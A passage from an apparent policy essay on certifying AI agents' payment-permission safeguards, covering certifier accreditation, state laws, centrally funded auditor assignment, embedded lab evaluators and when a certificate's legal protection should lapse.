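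ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. A certifier accredited under it should understand AI, but may never have tested whether a payment could bypass a permission gate. A safe harbour for permission should therefore require certifiers to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 specifically for the permission standard.

Accreditation takes time and money, which favours large firms, and it didn't prevent the PIP scandal, even though TÜV Rheinland had official approval throughout. One improvement would be to test certifiers as auditors test approvers, by sending them systems with known faults. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar tests for individual evaluators, modelled on forensic laboratories' proficiency tests. They would hide some of these tests in the evaluators' routine work where possible. A certifier that misses one fault in five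 would have an 89 per cent chance of failing at least one of ten such tests. Each test would be expensive, because somebody would have to build a convincing faulty system and pose as its developer.

California's SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, sets minimum criteria that the state's agency must consider before designating an independent verification organisation (IVO). They cover the organisation's ability to assess risks, its technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest, and its independence from the company it examines. An IVO may accept payment from that company "at reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

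That rule prohibits a bonus for passing but doesn't address repeat business. The certifier in the example can charge the same fee whether it passes or fails the firm and still lose $2 million if the firm leaves. Requiring developers to keep the same certifier for several years would help, but it would also trap them with an incompetent one.

The agency's procedures for suspending or terminating a designation must cover six kinds of failing:

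- not following appropriate standards
- misrepresenting important facts in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts doubt on integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

These are sensible, but the agency will have trouble detecting most of them from what IVOs must report. Each IVO's annual report covers its methods and any changes to its funding, governance or application, and the IVO may redact trade secrets. The report doesn't have to include how many systems the IVO examined or how many it failed. The agency should want those figures, because an IVO that has passed all 60 of its applicants might be lenient.

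A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, with registration due by 2029. It includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the publication that the laws give businesses a better view of the assessors they can hire and are a first step towards requiring more audits. A registry is cheap and helps people find an auditor, but it can also help a developer find a lenient one.

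Illinois is the first state to make audits compulsory. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. This guarantees work for auditors and prevents developers from avoiding scrutiny by going without a certificate. Kalkar and colleagues note that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but that the law names no authority to designate them. It is hard to interpret "financially independent" if the developer pays for the audit. An auditor with 40 clients can withstand losing one, but the law covers only a handful of companies, so an auditor that specialises in this work might depend on two or three of them.

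### Taking the choice away from the developer

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for certification without choosing the certifier. They draw partly on the American body that oversees company auditors, which collects compulsory fees from public companies. Developers would pay into a common fund in advance. For each examination, a separately governed administrator would then invite certifiers to submit plans, rule out those without the necessary skills, and compare the prices of the rest. The developer could object to the administrator's choice only if the certifier had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications.

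The certifier would be paid in stages for completing its planned work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating examinations, and neither the companies nor the original certifier could veto its use.

Disputes over access would go to an arbitration authority. A developer that refused to hand over the gate's source code, for example, would have to propose an alternative, and the authority would make a binding decision. Disputes over the findings would go to a panel of certifiers who had taken no part in the examination. Separating the two makes sense because access disputes are mainly about confidentiality, while disputes over findings are mainly about evidence.

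Good experimental evidence for this approach comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent did. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

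The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much central payment achieved by itself. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than an examination of an AI agent. But the experiment is still much stronger evidence than anyone has for a rule against result-based fees.

The main difficulty is political, because a compulsory fund needs legislation. Kalkar and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan don't exist yet. A voluntary safe harbour offers an easier route, because the legislature can limit protection to developers whose certifier came from the fund. The extra cost would probably be modest. If each developer paid $1 million a year and the administrator spent a tenth of that on running the fund, the overhead would be $100,000 per developer. That is much less than the $2 million a year that the firm in the earlier example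 gained by choosing a lenient certifier over an honest one.

The administrator could also do its job badly. Certifiers would want to please the administrator instead of the developers, and a government hostile to AI, or too friendly to it, could influence which certifiers the administrator appoints. Brundage and colleagues list cheaper measures that don't need a fund, including disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. These measures are worth having in any case, but they would still let the developer choose its certifier.

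### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise. These evaluators assess models and company practices but don't issue certificates. They still face the same questions as certifiers about who chooses them, what they can see and what gets published.

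Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture has a group that helps companies adopt Claude, so it has an interest in Claude's success. Kalkar and colleagues would bar certifiers from selling advice to the companies they examine, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. That rule might not cover Accenture, because it sells its Claude services to other companies. A standard should therefore also exclude certifiers that earn money from selling or installing the developer's products.

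On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They also agreed that a board-level committee would review reports on their internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing these commitments. The accord also did not specify how evaluators would carry out their reviews, so a company could keep its promise by hiring an evaluator of its choice and showing it very little.

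The two laboratories soon disagreed with evaluators over publication. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The laboratories worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The worry is legitimate, but the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones that reveal a risk.

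Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR, a non-profit evaluator. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to the access Anthropic's own risk teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need approval to publish.

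Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic also compares its arrangement with evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful, but it makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

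OpenAI's terms seem tighter. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which employees they can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but others reached similar conclusions. Safety researchers told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

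According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that assessors receive source code, training data and monitoring systems when an evaluation needs them. This is more access than most outside evaluators have had. But Goodfire's work is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to consulting than to auditing.

Employees also have to feel free to talk to the certifier. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. A certifier should be able to choose whom it interviews and meet them without a manager present, and the standard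 should forbid retaliation against interviewees.

Evaluators can also hold back criticism because they depend on developers for access. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI in 2026. They told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Their account shows that replacing the developer's fee isn't enough. The law also has to guarantee access, so that evaluators can return after publishing unfavourable findings.

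### When a certificate stops counting

A certifier that finds a serious fault can suspend the certificate while the developer repairs the system, or withdraw it permanently. Under ISO/IEC 17065, people who took no part in the original decision must decide any appeal. For a safe harbour, the certifier should publish each suspension the same day, since customers may want to switch the agent off.

A developer that loses legal protection worth millions through a suspension will probably threaten to sue the certifier. Protection should nonetheless stop during an appeal, because otherwise every suspended developer would appeal to gain time. If the appeal succeeds, protection should be restored for the whole suspension, so that the developer isn't left liable because of the certifier's mistake.

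It is harder to decide whether protection should cover harm that occurred before the suspension. Suppose the software firm releases an update on 1 March that lets the purchasing agent keep a banking session open in its browser. On 10 April the agent uses it to send $40,000 to a fraudster. The certifier finds the fault and suspends the certificate on 1 June, then withdraws it on 1 August. If protection lapses only on withdrawal, the firm is protected from liability for a loss caused by its own breach of the standard. It also gains by slowing the certifier's investigation.

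If protection lapses from the date of the breach, the firm has none in April, which is the right result. But such a rule can make a certificate worthless, as the payment-card industry has shown. Companies that handle card payments have to meet a security standard called PCI DSS, and outside assessors check the large ones. Visa offered a "safe harbor" from its fines, but only if an investigation after a security breach found that the company had been fully compliant when the breach happened.

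Heartland Payment Systems, an American processor, passed its assessment in April 2008. That year criminals stole the details of about 130 million cards from it. In March 2009 Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, weeks before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from it.

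Visa's record does not establish that the standard works, or that only companies that neglect it get hacked. An investigator examining a theft will usually find some lapse, whether or not it contributed to the theft, because PCI DSS has more than 200 detailed requirements. If a careful company meets each one on 99 per cent of days, and the lapses are unrelated, it meets all 200 on only about 13 per cent of days. Visa also had an interest in finding non-compliance, because it could then impose fines.

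A permission standard can avoid this by ending protection from the date of the breach, but only for harm that the breach could have contributed to. The developer should have to prove that the breach could not have contributed to the harm. In the earlier example, the firm would lose its protection for the April payment because of the stored banking session. It would not lose protection for failing to notify the certifier of a new screen layout, unless the layout had misled the approver. A court or an independent arbitrator should decide, since the certifier may want to defend its own work.

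The rule should be more lenient when the customer causes the breach. If the manufacturer secretly gives its agent another bank login, the developer should lose protection only once it knows or should have known about the login. The developer would still have to produce the approval for any disputed payment.

A certifier can also lose its own approval. In 2021 the FTC removed a programme run by Aristotle, a technology company, from its list of children's privacy safe harbours after raising concerns about how well the programme monitored its members. Member websites could no longer rely on it, however careful they had been. SB 813 provides for suspending an IVO but has no rule for audits the IVO has already completed. A drafter could give developers 90 days to find another certifier, unless they knew the examination was a sham.

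### Competing certifiers or a public one

Supporters of competition expect it to raise standards. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a short paper presented to legislators in Minnesota, argues that expert verifiers can update their methods faster than governments can amend rules. The state would set the goals, license the verifiers and remove any that lost their independence. Companies with safer systems would then gain an advantage over competitors.

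This plan's weakness is that each verifier would also develop its own technical criteria, so a developer could shop for an easy standard as well as an easy examiner. Even with a single standard and honest certifiers, shopping makes a faulty system more likely to pass. If each certifier independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, and the developer can try five of them, the chance that at least one passes the system is about 41 per cent.

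A single public certifier would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one. It could also see every failed application and every incident, and would learn from them faster than several rivals that kept their records private. But it would need many staff. Suppose 300 products each need one full examination a year, taking four people eight weeks, and six retests for new models, each taking the same team a week. That comes to 16,800 person-weeks a year, or about 365 staff, with skills that AI companies pay far more for than governments do. Kalkar and colleagues warn that salary caps, funding limits and changes of government could all weaken a public body. If the certifier overlooked a type of fault, every certified product might have it. A long queue would also leave safe systems without certificates.

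A permission standard would probably work best if several certifiers applied the same set of clauses and a public administrator assigned and paid them. This would keep most of the capacity of a market without letting developers choose the easiest examiner. The administrator should also employ a small technical team to repeat, say, one examination in twenty, without telling certifiers in advance which ones. With 300 products, that would mean 15 repeat examinations a year, which would require about ten staff.
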